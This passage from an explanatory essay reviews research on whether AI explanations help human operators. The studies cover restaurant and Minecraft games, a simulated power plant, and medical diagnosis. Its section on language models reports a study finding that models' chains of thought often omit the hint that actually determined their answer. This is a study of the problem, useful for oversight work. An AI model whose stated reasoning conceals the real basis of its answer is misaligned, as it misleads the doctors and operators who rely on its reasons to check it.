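Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers focus less on explanations and more on which parts of a task people and machines should each do. The second suggestion is sensible, but the data don't fully support the first. An average over many kinds of explanation could hide a benefit in the few cases where checking became much easier, as it did in the large mazes. Results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations may work differently with different types of AI. They also measured overall performance, so an explanation that helped people catch mistakes but made them reject good advice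 would have appeared useless. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an operator whose missed failures do far more harm than needless overrides.

### Explaining what the advice is for

Another approach is to tell people the purpose of a recommendation. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) tested this in a game where the player runs a restaurant kitchen and must deliver several meals on time. One version of the decision aid recommended only the next action, such as "Chop the tomato." A second version gave a *subgoal explanation*, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." A third listed every dish that could use the chopped tomato.

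The researchers analysed 105 online players in seven groups of 15. Three groups had an aid that was right about 85% of the time. Its bad advice was always a sensible kitchen action for a later meal, which would delay the current one. All three groups followed good advice about equally often. Players with subgoal explanations avoided more of the bad advice in both games they played with the aid, but the difference was significant in only one.

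The explanation worked because players could check it against the screen, which showed when each meal was due. Advice to start a later dish looked wrong as soon as the aid named the dish. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, because the screen displayed the little task knowledge that players needed. An explanation could help the operator of the leaking tank in the same way. A message that the valve has opened further "to hold the level" would look suspicious to an operator who knows that nobody is drawing more liquid from the tank.

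Das and colleagues tested only one kind of mistake, the kind that naming the meal exposes. If the aid had told players to take the salmon off the heat too early, the explanation "for the salmon meal" would have sounded reasonable. The researchers also defined the subgoals in advance. An aid that gets both the purpose and the action wrong could give a consistent explanation for bad advice.

In a final game without any aid, players who had received subgoal explanations delivered their meals with less delay than those who had received only recommendations from the unreliable aid. Explanations might therefore reduce the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. However, Das and colleagues do not report that players who had received explanations had a significant advantage over those who had never had an aid.

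Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Let people fail!*, suggest that learning without help may be better still. They gave 55 people half an hour to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Forty-four could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why, while 11 had to learn by trial and error. The 11 ended up knowing more about the task. The comparison is rough, because that group was small and the researchers ran the computer sessions in Germany and the robot sessions in Italy. The result still fits Bainbridge's point about learning through practice, since an operator who can always ask for the reason may seldom need to work it out.

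### Explanations when time is short

Reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in the video game Minecraft. Thirty people each built the same house three times, as fast as they could, with a computer-controlled partner that fetched and crafted materials. They had no explanation in one round, a short phrase describing what the partner was doing in another, and in the third a *decision tree*, a branching diagram of the rules by which the partner chose its actions.

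Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also covered how the partner interpreted their actions. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, so the display only distracted them.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever the researchers paused it. Those who saw the decision tree were better at understanding the partner's choices and predicting its next move. The explanation gave people a more accurate mental model, but in the timed task this was not worth the attention it took.

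The evidence on experts is thin. Paleja and colleagues divided their participants into 17 experts and 13 novices only after seeing how fast each built the house alone, and even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The machine partner was designed to cooperate, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of explanations only while the machine worked well. A display that slows an expert by a few seconds on every flight might still help on the one flight where the automation goes wrong. Designers could reduce the delay by showing a short status message during the task and keeping the full rules for training.

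Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide for choosing a display. Both experts and novices rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the tree did not make either group faster.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Large language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, and many also write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps leading to the answer. A map over an X-ray is calculated from the model's workings, however crudely, but a written explanation is just more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. An operator who reads it may therefore not learn even how the machine decides, which Chen and colleagues argue is the only thing an explanation can show.

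*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions what determined its answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, then examined the cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment shows that a chain of thought can look complete and still omit the main cause of the answer.

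Something similar could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose a referring doctor writes "probably pneumonia" in the notes, and a model adopts the suggestion but cites shadows on the X-ray as its reason. The next doctor would take this for an independent second opinion. With the biased X-ray model, an alert clinician could at least see that the colour lay over the bones. There would be no such clue if a language model relied on the patient's age but wrote about the lungs.

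Asking for more reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the models' responses were biased, the benefit shrank markedly, and neither more chain-of-thought reasoning nor further analysis restored it.

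Written reasons can still help an operator who checks whether they are true. If a model cites a potassium reading of 6.1 to support its advice and the chart shows 4.1, the doctor has good grounds to reject the advice, whether or not that reading drove the answer. Finding no such flaw is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, and its strength depends on how often wrong answers come with visible flaws.

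Suppose again that the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, with the same payoffs (1, −4 and 0) and the same 80% threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose also that the operator finds an apparent flaw in the reasons for nine of the 90 right answers, since both people and models can give clumsy arguments for true conclusions.

| | Operator sees flaws in 6 of the 10 wrong answers | Operator sees flaws in 2 of the 10 wrong answers |
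|---|---|---|
| Answers with an apparent flaw | 15, of which 60% are right | 11, of which 82% are right |
| Answers with no apparent flaw | 85, of which 95% are right | 89, of which 91% are right |
| Best policy | Overrule the 15 | Accept everything |
| Average payoff per decision | 0.65 | 0.5 |

If the model's wrong answers usually come with visibly bad reasons, reading the reasons raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.65. If the model writes almost equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, even an answer with an apparent flaw is more than 80% likely to be right, so the operator does best to accept every answer and gains nothing from reading the reasons. If a model gets better at writing plausible arguments without getting more accurate, its operators could move from the left-hand column to the right. An employer can find out which column applies by giving staff answers already known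 to be right or wrong and counting how often they find fault with each kind.
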